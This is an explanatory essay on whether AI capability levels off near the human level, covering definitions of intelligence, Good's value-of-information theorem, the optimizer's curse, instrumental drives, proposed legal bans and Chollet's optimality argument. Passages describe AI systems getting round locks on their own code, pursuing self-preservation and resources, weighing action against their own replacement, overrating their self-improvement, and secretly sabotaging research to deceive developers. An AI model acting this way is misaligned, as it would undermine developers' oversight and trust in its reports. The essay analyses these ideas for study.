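# Whether Intelligence Levels Off Near the Human Level

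## What a plateau near the human level would be

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) risk disagree about whether the rapid improvement in AI systems will continue past human ability or level off near it. In this dispute, a plateau is a level at which intelligence stays for a long time because something holds it there, so a pause of a year or two while engineers wait for new chips would not count. One side argues that greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, so people will keep wanting more of it, and that there is no particular reason for progress to stop at the human level. The other side argues that intelligence has a limit and people are already near it, or that past a certain point more intelligence stops helping with practical aims.

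### Three claims

People who expect AI to level off near the human level may mean any of three things, and they often shift between them.

The upper-bound claim is that AI cannot become much more intelligent than people. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kelly (2017) asked, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" He argued that every physical quantity known to science, including temperature and speed, is finite, and saw no reason for intelligence to be the exception.

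The low-returns claim is that AI could become far more intelligent but achieve little more as a result. Kelly also holds this view. He calls the belief that only a lack of thinking power limits progress "thinkism", and argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider.

The no-motive claim is that AI could become far more intelligent than humans, and would achieve a great deal if it did, but nobody has a reason to build it. Machines with the abilities of clerks, assembly-line workers and junior managers might already supply all the abundance people want.

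Evidence for one of these claims is often no evidence for another. A single machine far above the best humans at most tasks would refute the upper-bound claim but not the low-returns claim. Low returns would limit what AI accomplishes, and would limit its intelligence only indirectly. If extra intelligence were cheap, it might keep rising for decades while accomplishing little, and it would level off only if people stopped paying for something that did not help them. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, *Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Davis (2014) objected to two assumptions, either of which could be wrong without the other being wrong: that intelligence is a potentially infinite quantity, and that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

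### What counts as intelligence

Whether greater intelligence serves any goal depends a good deal on what the word means. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turn the phrase into a formula. An agent, written $\pi$, exchanges signals with an environment, written $\mu$, which might be a game, a puzzle or a job. The agent acts; the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and it never exceeds 1. The agent's intelligence is a weighted sum over all the environments in a very large set $E$, roughly those that a computer could simulate:

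$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so every extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, gets a very low score because it does superbly in one fairly complex environment and badly nearly everywhere else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded scores higher. The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every possible environment and every possible future before each move, and that no computer can run. So intelligence in this sense has an upper bound, but nothing in the formula implies that people are near it.

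With intelligence defined this way, "more intelligence serves any goal" is nearly true by definition, since an agent that was no better at achieving goals would not count as more intelligent. But the score is an average, so a more intelligent agent can still do worse in a particular case. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers yes gets the note. An intelligent player soon says yes every time, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who had not spotted the pattern might say no and survive.

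If intelligence is defined by what it achieves, then its returns are positive on average by definition. This is weak support for a prediction about AI, because the definition leaves the size of the returns open. The definition also makes the low-returns claim hard to state. An AI whose extra cleverness achieved nothing would not count as more intelligent, so the low-returns claim would turn into the upper-bound claim. Either side of the debate can run into this circularity problem.

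In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued for defining intelligence differently, as efficiency at acquiring skills. He considered skill itself poor evidence of intelligence because developers can increase it as much as they like with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. Under his definition, if two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks unknown to them in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

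In this sense of the word, the link between intelligence and success becomes a factual matter. A slow learner with a vast amount of practice can beat a quick learner with little, so the value of quick learning depends on how scarce experience is. A chess program can play itself millions of times, and there faster learning mostly saves computing power. In a new epidemic, where nobody gets a second try, it might decide the outcome. A limit on learning efficiency would also not be a limit on skill. (Chollet saw no *a priori* reason, in any case, to treat human efficiency as an upper bound.)

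Many people use "intelligence" more narrowly, to mean the ability to solve abstract problems like those in IQ tests. Lewis Terman, the psychologist behind the Stanford-Binet test, called it the ability to carry on abstract thinking. Legg and Hutter object that this only moves the difficulty to defining abstract thinking, which is fair, but the notion is still usable. Whether more of this ability helps win elections or cure diseases is an empirical question. IQ scores do predict academic performance well, but that is evidence about differences within the human range, and we can infer little from it about what lies above. IQ also places a person relative to a population with an average of 100, so it isn't clear what it would mean for a machine to have an IQ of 10,000.

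For the question of a plateau, the most workable definition of intelligence is skill at finding and choosing actions that achieve goals across many kinds of task. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but it excludes the agent's knowledge, resources and authority. A president gets more done than an equally intelligent clerk because the president has more authority. With everything but intelligence held fixed, one can ask how much more of a goal an agent achieves when its intelligence rises. Some gain is still almost guaranteed, but people disagree about how large it would be.

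### Whether intelligence is one quantity

All three definitions treat intelligence as something a system can have more or less of, which Kelly thinks is a mistake. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than any person. He thinks there are many kinds of thinking that vary separately, with each species or machine having its own mixture, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He also argues that every engineering design involves tradeoffs, so no single machine will ever do everything better than people do.

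Davis's complaint is more specific. Bostrom wrote differential equations for intelligence, as though it were a single number, and Davis thinks the expectation of a quick passage from human to superhuman intelligence leans heavily on that simplification. Processing speed and memory size are single numbers, Davis grants, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence. Running faster only saves time: if machine B is ten times as fast as machine A, then A can do anything B can for someone willing to wait ten times as long. (In a race or a war, of course, the waiting is the whole problem.)

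Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, explain why a weighted total across every kind of task does not settle how intelligent something is. One set of weights might yield an intelligence of 3.56, while another equally plausible set would yield something very different. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace much of the disagreement over AI risk to whether intelligence can be measured on a single scale. Realists, who take intelligence to be one universal capacity, tend to see superintelligence as the main danger. Pluralists, who see many capacities that nobody can rank together, look for separate dangers in separate uses. Realists have trouble saying what a universally best navigator would be, because a method that works in one environment can fail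 in another. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by adding up the distances and directions they have walked, which suits featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest. Pluralists have a different problem if they count every creature as intelligent by the standards of its own niche, because anything that survives is then intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, agree in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, that it is not. They also agree that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power, and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks. They say none of this is a reason to expect a limit near the human range, because animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, and humans still far outstrip chimpanzees.

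This seems right as an objection to Kelly's conclusion. Squirrels are better than people at one kind of memory, but people still decide what happens to the forest. Even without a common scale, one system can be far ahead of another if it is better at most of the things that affect the outcome. But the chimpanzee comparison cannot establish that a similar advantage over people is possible. Davis notes that the much larger growth in brain size and complexity before humans appeared brought no comparable gain in power, and asks whether a superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse.

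### What "human level" can mean

If intelligence has many dimensions, the human level can't be a single point on a scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call it a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. It shifts because people tend to drop a test of intelligence once machines pass it, as they did with chess. It is vague because there is no agreed way to weigh enormous recall against mistakes that few humans would make. It is arguably unprincipled because it takes one species as the measure, although apes presumably have general intelligence too. They expect AI to remain "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. Also in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* The two papers barely conflict, because the human level is not a fixed standard.

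The human level is easier to judge task by task. On any task, human performance ranges from that of an ordinary adult to that of the best expert, and a system can fall below, within or above that range. There may also be headroom, which is the distance between the best expert's performance and the best possible. Chess turned out to have plenty of headroom, while tic-tac-toe has none because a careful adult already plays it perfectly.

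A plateau near the human level would mean that, on most tasks people care about, the best systems stay inside the human range or slightly above it for a long time. Because the claim is about most tasks, a few superhuman skills, such as the arithmetic calculators have done for decades, do not refute it, and a few persistent failures are not enough to establish it. A plateau rules out superintelligence, Bostrom's word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Many outcomes fall between a plateau and superintelligence, including AI that is far ahead of people on half of what matters and stuck on the rest.

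### Cost and returns

Writers use "diminishing returns" in two senses. It can mean that each further step in intelligence takes more research, computing power and data than the last. It can also mean that each step adds less than the last to what an agent achieves.

Bostrom's best-known equation concerns how hard it is to increase intelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, part of a 2014 reading guide to his book, says that the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power (the effort that goes into making a system smarter) divided by recalcitrance (how strongly the system resists that effort). The guide lists better diet and public health as a route to smarter people with "steeply diminishing returns", which it equates with increasing recalcitrance, since each further improvement in nutrition adds less intelligence. Whether smarter people get more done is a separate question. Kelly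 addresses both questions in a single article. He quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil as saying that each added level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms, which is an argument about how hard it is to increase intelligence. His argument that physicists need a collider is about how much greater intelligence can get done.

Rising recalcitrance slows growth without necessarily ending it. Suppose AI does the research, so that optimization power grows in proportion to intelligence, $I$. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to $I$, growth is linear. If it rises in proportion to $I^2$, the rate of change is proportional to $1/I$, and intelligence grows with the square root of time, ever more slowly but with no upper bound. A strict bound requires recalcitrance to become infinite at some finite level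 of intelligence. A practical plateau only requires recalcitrance so high that decades pass without a noticeable gain. Low returns affect growth in this equation only by reducing optimization power, if the people paying for the research see no benefit and stop funding it.

### From 1965 to 2026

The idea that nothing would hold AI at the human level goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever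 make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some later quotations leave out this condition, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it.

Good's argument starts with a machine that already surpasses every human, so it assumes, without giving a reason, that the upper-bound claim is false. It is mainly about how hard further improvement is, since it relies on better designers being able to reach the next step. Good also thought building such a machine was urgent, writing that the survival of man depends on its early construction (quoted on organism.earth).

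Bostrom developed this into a longer argument in a 2014 book. He described a crossover point, after which a system's own work drives most of its further improvement, and judged that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he did not rule out decades. Critics challenged the argument's foundations. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that the book's biggest problem is how little it discusses what intelligence is.

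As of December 2026, the question is no longer hypothetical. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) collects the main indicators. The length of software task that the best systems can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. This year AI systems found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, and a mathematician working with one of these systems proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to the evaluation organisation METR, Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and most of the current acceleration is probably due to AI itself.

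Williams contrasts what he calls the superintelligence perspective, which expects self-improving AI and then radical change within a few years, with a "responsible" scepticism that he leans towards himself. These sceptics accept the indicators but expect self-improvement to go more slowly, superintelligence to be more uneven and less powerful, and the effects on the world to be more gradual. Williams concedes that their strongest arguments concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction.

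## The argument that any goal is better served by greater intelligence

One argument against the no-motive claim is that almost any goal gives a system a reason to become more intelligent. In March 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a ten-minute conference talk about a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he points out that if such a system makes its algorithms more efficient or learns faster, it will play better chess from then on. The same is true of a system with any other goal, so he expected powerful AI systems to have a strong motive to improve themselves. He thought that locking them out of their own code would do little to prevent this, because a clever system would treat the lock as another problem to solve, perhaps by building a second system to run the improved code.

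In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) made this argument part of a more general theory. He argued that certain intermediate aims help with so many different final goals that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them, even agents with goals as odd as counting the grains of sand on Boracay. These aims include staying in existence, acquiring resources, and cognitive enhancement. Cognitive enhancement helps because better reasoning tends to produce better decisions.

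Getting from there to the conclusion that AI will not level off near the human level takes several steps:

1. An agent has a goal, and it picks actions by how well it expects them to serve that goal.
2. For almost any goal, a more intelligent agent picks better actions.
3. So the agent, and anyone who shares its goal, has a reason to make it more intelligent.
4. That reason does not run out at the human level.
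5. Somebody who has the reason is able to act on it, and does.

If all of this holds, human-level AI is not an equilibrium, because someone who could change that state has a reason to. *The Problem*, a position document from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, states the conclusion flatly: "There isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities." Most of the dispute over motives is about the last step of the argument, but the earlier steps also need some qualification.

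Not every program has a goal in the sense the argument requires. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of positions and moves that its designers gave it. With more computing power the program will search more moves, but it can't decide to acquire a second computer, because it can only choose chess moves. This is right about ordinary chess engines, but Omohundro's robot models the world outside the game and can act in it. According to MIRI, the leading AI companies are trying to build systems that pursue goals through long and unpredictable tasks, because such systems are useful.

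A few goals would favour less intelligence. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible. The claim that greater intelligence serves "almost any goal" allows for exceptions like this, and it is hard to see who would pay to build such an AI.

### The value of free information

The mathematical core of the argument comes from I. J. Good, who also predicted the intelligence explosion. In 1967, Good published a proof in a three-page note on why people should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out this proof.

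Good considered an agent that always chooses the act with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The agent can choose an act $a$ now, or it can first run a free experiment, see the result $e$, and then choose. Good showed that

$$\sum_{e} P(e)\,\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid e]\;\;\ge\;\;\max_{a}\,\sum_{e} P(e)\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid e]$$

The left side is the expected utility of looking first, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing at once. They differ only in the position of the "max". An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each result, while an agent that chooses at once must pick one act for all of them. Since the first agent can ignore the result and choose as the second would, it can't expect to do worse. The two sides are equal when the same act is best whatever the experiment shows.

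Frank Ramsey had proved much the same thing in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931. One of her examples was a photographer who can take pictures only in fine weather and must decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday. Suppose the trip earns 10 if the weather is fine and 0 if it rains, with equal chances, and staying at home earns 6. Without a forecast, the photographer stays at home, because the trip earns only 5 on average. With a perfect forecast, the photographer would travel on fine Sundays and stay at home on wet ones, for an average of $\tfrac12(10)+\tfrac12(6)=8$. The forecast is therefore worth 2. If it cost 3, a photographer who bought it would end up with 5 on average instead of 6.

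A forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 1. A forecast that is right 60 per cent of the time contains some information but is worth nothing, because even after hearing "fine" the photographer could expect only 6 from the trip, which is no better than staying at home. Accuracy therefore has no value up to 60 per cent, and above that its value rises steadily to a maximum of 2 for a perfect forecast.

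Good's theorem is about evidence and assumes an agent that already reasons perfectly, so it does not strictly cover an agent that becomes more intelligent. One way to extend it is to treat the answer to a hard calculation as a result the agent can look up, much as Good counted consulting one's own records as an observation. Another is to include the new acts that intelligence finds, since adding an act to a list can't lower the value of the best act on it. Suppose the photographer thinks of an indoor portrait session that pays 9 in any weather. That idea is worth more than a perfect forecast. Once the session is an option, knowing the weather would raise the average only from 9 to 9.5.

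The theorem therefore supports only a weak form of the claim that more intelligence serves almost any goal. For an ideal agent, the expected gain is not negative before subtracting the resources used, and its size depends on the decision.

### When more intelligence does not help

Bostrom was careful about this, more so than some people who cite him. He writes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. An agent with inconsistent beliefs about probabilities could in theory lose money to a shrewd bookmaker, but one that never meets a bookmaker, or never bets, has little reason to tidy its beliefs. Intelligence also takes time, effort and storage. The larva of the sea squirt swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. (Bostrom adds that academics sometimes observe something similar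 in colleagues who get tenure.)

A more worrying possibility is that searching harder makes decisions worse. If an agent ranks acts with a faulty measure, considering more acts can lead it to pick a worse one, even though the best act under consideration is at least as good as before.

The mild form of this is the optimizer's curse. When an agent estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one it has overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports that when all the options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by an average of about 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error with three options, and about two with thirty. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, confirm that this shortfall shrinks as the true values move further apart. The shortfall doesn't necessarily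 mean the agent chose badly, since when all the options are equally good, it does as well with the most overrated one as with any other.

Considering more options can lead to a worse choice when some estimates are much noisier than others. A commenter on the same article describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One box is labeled 50, and that estimate is exact. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their estimates can be off by as much as 19 in either direction, and the highest is 60. Someone who compares all ten labels and takes the box marked 60 gets 45 coins, while someone who looked only at the first box would have gotten 50.

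Harm can also arise when the measure is systematically wrong. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) considers a system that generates many candidate answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. If the scoring errors are ordinary bell-curve noise, the winner's true quality still rises slowly as the number of candidates grows. In practice it often rises and then falls, and noise of that kind can't explain the fall. A small model in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) has a faulty score that overrates some rare, bad outputs. As selection by this score becomes stricter, true reward climbs from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then drops towards 0.10, because the process ends up selecting almost only the worst of the overrated outputs. More data may not help. In an example from *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), a model with the wrong shape, fitted to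 unlimited data, recommends a treatment that achieves nothing while predicting a result about as good as the best one available.

This is consistent with Good's argument, which assumes an agent that knows how reliable its evidence is. The standard remedy for the curse is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, so that noisy estimates count for less. In the coin example, this would favour the box marked 50. Critics ask where the prior should come from, and one expects the problem to be about as serious for a superintelligence, because the universe will always be more complicated than any model of it. I think all this supports a narrower conclusion than "more intelligence can backfire".

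An agent whose ability to generate plans exceeds its ability to judge them may choose worse as it searches more. If intelligence is skill at choosing actions, an agent that does so has not become more intelligent.

The problem does affect AI systems that try to improve themselves. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small language models rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a set of test questions. The researchers also scored the rewrites on 600 questions that the loop never used. After the first round, only 4 to 39 per cent of the rewrites were real improvements on the instruction then in use. With 16 test questions, the loop's final score exceeded its true accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. So a system may have good reason to improve itself and still judge poorly whether it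 has. But larger tests shrink the error, so the problem makes self-improvement harder but does not prevent it.

Other agents create a different kind of exception. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a psychologist who predicts which of two boxes you would pick if you knew nothing about them, and puts a dollar in that one. Someone then offers you a note naming the right box, and the note is 90 per cent reliable. If you leave it unread, you can expect to get the dollar. If you read it, you will follow it, and your chance falls to 90 per cent. Good's proof assumes that the value of choosing without the information equals the expected value of the best single act. Here it is higher, because whichever box you pick will hold the dollar, even though you can't be certain beforehand that either particular box does. A plot summary that spoils a crime novel violates another of the proof's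 assumptions, that learning something doesn't change the value of your options. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem also fails for agents whose beliefs are too vague to express as exact probabilities.

In bargaining and conflict, an agent can benefit from limiting its own options. An agent that visibly recalculates its interests at every turn can't make a credible threat or promise. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with observing that an agent might add a desire for retribution to its goals, and show this to its rivals, so that they leave it alone. But working out when to avoid information or make a binding promise takes intelligence. These cases give an agent reasons to avoid particular facts and options. They give it a reason to be less intelligent overall only if others can see how intelligent it is and refuse to deal with it for that reason.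 Even then, nothing suggests that the human level would be best.

### The evolutionary challenge

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that the record does not show intelligence helping animals survive, as one might expect if it helped with almost any goal. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years and cyanobacteria at least 2.7 billion, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and has already developed several means of destroying itself. The animals that survived the asteroid impact 66 million years ago tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to burrow or live in water, and palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the traits that helped. Among living mammals, species with larger brains face a higher risk of extinction because large brains mean longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters.

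The comparison of lifespans is weaker than it looks. It sets a single species, *Homo sapiens*, against the horseshoe crabs, a lineage of several genera. The lineage that led to people is just as old and has also survived. Klotz also picks out the longest-lived lineages and asks whether they are intelligent, but nearly every lineage that went extinct lacked general intelligence too. Testing whether intelligence helps would require comparing the survival rates of intelligent and unintelligent lineages, and only one species has general intelligence.

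The mass extinctions are better evidence because they compare many species under the same stress. But they only show that modest differences in animal intelligence did not help much against an asteroid. Klotz concedes that no species has ever been intelligent enough to foresee and prevent an impact, but replies that the benefits of such intelligence are speculative. That is fair, but it leaves open whether that much intelligence would help. The finding about mammals concerns the demands of growing a brain inside a mother, which do not apply to AI development.

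The members of a species need not have its survival as a goal. Klotz himself distinguishes species survival from individual survival, citing evidence that birds with relatively large brains have lower death rates. A trait that helps each individual can spread even if it eventually ruins the species. So his best point, that general intelligence has produced nuclear weapons and may produce engineered pandemics, does little to support a plateau. It suggests instead that agents may keep acquiring intelligence for good reasons of their own and together cause a disaster that none of them wanted.

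### From a reason to an outcome

A person may always have a reason to want more of something and still stop acquiring it. Most people would like more money, but most of them stop working at some point in the day. A developer will stop improving its AI when the next improvement costs more than it is worth, even if every improvement still has some value. The instrumental argument does show that there is no particular reason for this stopping point to be near the human level. The stopping point would also move if improvements became cheaper, just as the photographer who refuses a forecast at a price of 3 will buy it when the price drops below 2.

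Even an agent with a modest goal may keep finding uses for more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to keep checking that there really are 32. Each check adds less than the one before, but if checking has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop. He thinks an agent with very ambitious goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence would value cognitive enhancement extremely highly, since it might then be able to shape the whole future. Between these cases, whether enhancement is worthwhile depends on the resources it takes, which Bostrom does not dispute.

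Competition among human developers can keep the motive to build more intelligent systems strong even when the absolute returns are small. A slightly better trading program or legal assistant may take most of its rival's business, although the world gains little from the difference. But commercial competition does not always favour intelligence. If customers only want the work of clerks and junior managers, the cheapest supplier may win. This is the most plausible version of the claim that developers would have no motive to build greater intelligence. It requires nearly all customers to be satisfied with that work, including armies, drug companies and the AI developers themselves, because a single well-funded buyer with a harder problem is enough to pay for the next step.

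Developers who fear the next step may take it anyway. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, notes that American firms defend their pace by saying that Chinese competitors would continue without them. This might be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, regardless of what the other does. Salib suggests it may instead be a stag hunt, in which each side would prefer to stop if it were sure the other had stopped. A stag hunt has an equilibrium in which both sides stop, so a plateau could in principle last without either giving up an advantage. Reaching that equilibrium requires trust or inspection, and Salib doubts that countries could currently rely on each other's promises.

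### Whether an AI would build its successor

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, is mainly interested in what the AI systems themselves would do. Omohundro had already seen the difficulty. If a system makes itself more capable but slightly alters its goals in the process, then judged by its present goals it may behave badly for the rest of its existence. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later essay on Omohundro's website, calls the utility function the most precious part of a system for this reason. Omohundro concluded that AI systems would improve themselves with great care. Salib concludes that most of them would refuse. (He adds that words like "fear" and "want" can be metaphors here. It is enough that the systems act as if they had reasons.)

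Suppose an AI that makes paperclips considers building a more capable one. If the new system gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, it will compete with the first AI for steel. The first AI could avoid this by training its successor on a single shared objective, but training does not reliably produce a system that values the objective it was trained on. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting all the keys, including the useless ones. Similarly, the first paperclip AI may have learned to value bending wire, and its successor may learn to value casting metal. The successor would make more paperclips, but it would be a failure by its maker's standards, and perhaps a dangerous one.

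Salib argues that whether an AI would act on this worry depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising the risk, improving AI, and aligning a more capable system with its own goals. He thinks they will probably arrive in that order, as they have among people. Most people can understand the risk, a few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. If so, an AI of roughly human ability would see the danger and stop, and progress would "plateau for a time", at least if the decision were left to the AI systems. This is one of the few arguments from motives that give a reason for a plateau near the human level in particular.

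The instrumental argument also has a gap, because greater intelligence serves an agent's goal only if the more intelligent agent still has that goal. Building a more intelligent successor can still be worth the risk. If a successor with the right goals would achieve ten times as much as its maker, and one with the wrong goals would achieve nothing the maker values, building it is the better gamble whenever the chance that it shares the maker's goals exceeds one in ten. Waiting until alignment is solved would be better still for an AI that can wait. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next year can't, and it might prefer a successor that probably shares its goals to one that probably doesn't.

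The larger weakness is that developers, not AI systems, currently decide whether to train the next model, and they will train it whether or not the present one has a reason to object. Salib replies that a small number of AI systems could cooperate more easily than people can, perhaps by showing each other their code, and might secretly sabotage research by corrupting data or adding bugs. To cause a plateau, they would have to deceive every capable developer in the world for years while those developers kept building new systems. Nothing like this has held back progress so far. METR estimates that AI itself probably accounts for most of the current acceleration, which is evidence against this scenario, although today's systems may lack lasting goals to protect.

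### A halt imposed by law

Governments could stop developers who would not stop on their own. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

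A law like this could hold intelligence at a real plateau, but it would override the motive to continue without removing it. If computing power and research methods kept improving during the ban, the forbidden step would become cheaper every year, more groups would be able to take it, and inspectors would have more places to watch. An American law would also leave foreign developers free to continue unless other governments passed and enforced similar laws. The plateau would last as long as the enforcement did, and if enforcement failed after a decade, progress might resume faster than before.

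## Whether human intelligence is close to an upper bound

If intelligence had an upper bound a little above the human level, that bound would limit AI without enforcement, unlike a ban, which would hold AI below a level that developers could otherwise reach. Some bound must exist, because a computer made of finite matter can't do unlimited thinking. People disagree about whether the human brain is already near it.

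### Chollet's ball

In March 2026 Chollet posted a short argument that human intelligence is close to an upper bound, which the economist Noah Smith quoted that July on the blog Noahpinion. Chollet called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and complained that people treat it like height, as a quantity that can always go up. He compared improving it to making a ball rounder, because at some point the ball is so nearly spherical that more polishing hardly matters. He granted that even smart individuals are not quite at the optimum, and that machines will be faster, hold more in mind at once and forget nothing. But he thinks people can get most of these advantages from outside tools.

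This is close to his 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. An engine is a fair comparison, because thermodynamics caps the share of heat it can turn into work. If an engine is already at 90 per cent of that cap, better design can get at most about 11 per cent more work from the same heat.

Learning has a theoretical optimum too, called Solomonoff induction. The ideal learner considers every program that might be producing what it sees, and gives a program $K$ bits long a starting weight of $2^{-K}$. It then drops each program that makes a wrong prediction. We can measure its errors in bits of surprise, with an event it gave probability $p$ adding $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The true program starts with a weight of $2^{-K}$, so the learner gives the true sequence at least that much probability, and its total surprise never exceeds $K$ bits. If the true program is 100 bits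 long, the total is at most 100 bits, even over a million observations. No computer can run this method, but it shows that Chollet's bound is a coherent idea.

How near a real learner comes to the optimum depends on the patterns it meets. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which Yudkowsky wrote in answer to an earlier essay by Chollet, illustrates this with a very simple learner, Laplace's rule of succession. The rule predicts the flips of a coin that may be biased. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives the next flip this probability of heads:

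$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Suppose the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time. Because the flips are random, even a forecaster who knew this from the start would incur about 841 bits of surprise on average over 1,000 flips. Laplace's rule starts with no information about the coin and incurs at most 10 bits more. No method could improve on it by more than about 1 per cent, so on this task it is already close to the limit that Chollet compares to a perfectly round ball.

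Suppose the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails. A child would notice within a dozen or so. Laplace's rule only counts heads and tails, so it keeps giving roughly even odds, and its total log loss over the 1,000 flips is about 1,000 bits. A learner can therefore do nearly perfectly on one kind of pattern and still fail on another. People may likewise be near the optimum on the patterns they notice while missing others entirely, and they would have trouble telling that they were missing any.

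Towell makes a version of this objection in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. He accepts that people are close to the best possible at learning from few examples, but only for the kinds of problem their ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a few companions or planning a few steps with a tool. People can hold roughly seven items in mind at once. Someone can write down 500 variables in a notebook, but they still have to think about them a few at a time and may never see a pattern that depends on all of them together. Towell's example is protein folding, which biologists with supercomputers failed to predict for decades before the AI system AlphaFold did.

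There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that any buildable mind has the greatest possible intelligence. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that a program able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must be about that complex, even with unlimited data and computing time. So for any real predictor, a more complex one could learn patterns that it can't. The proof doesn't show how many of those patterns would be useful, and Chollet could reply that people can already learn the ones that matter.

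### The ARC tests

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure efficiency at new tasks. For years people did much better on them than machines, and Towell still counted the gap as real evidence for Chollet's view. Most of that gap has since closed. The newest test, ARC-AGI-3, gives a system a set of simple video games without stating the rules or the goal. The scoring compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people take when they first see the game (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A score of 100 per cent means the system matched or beat the human baseline on every level.

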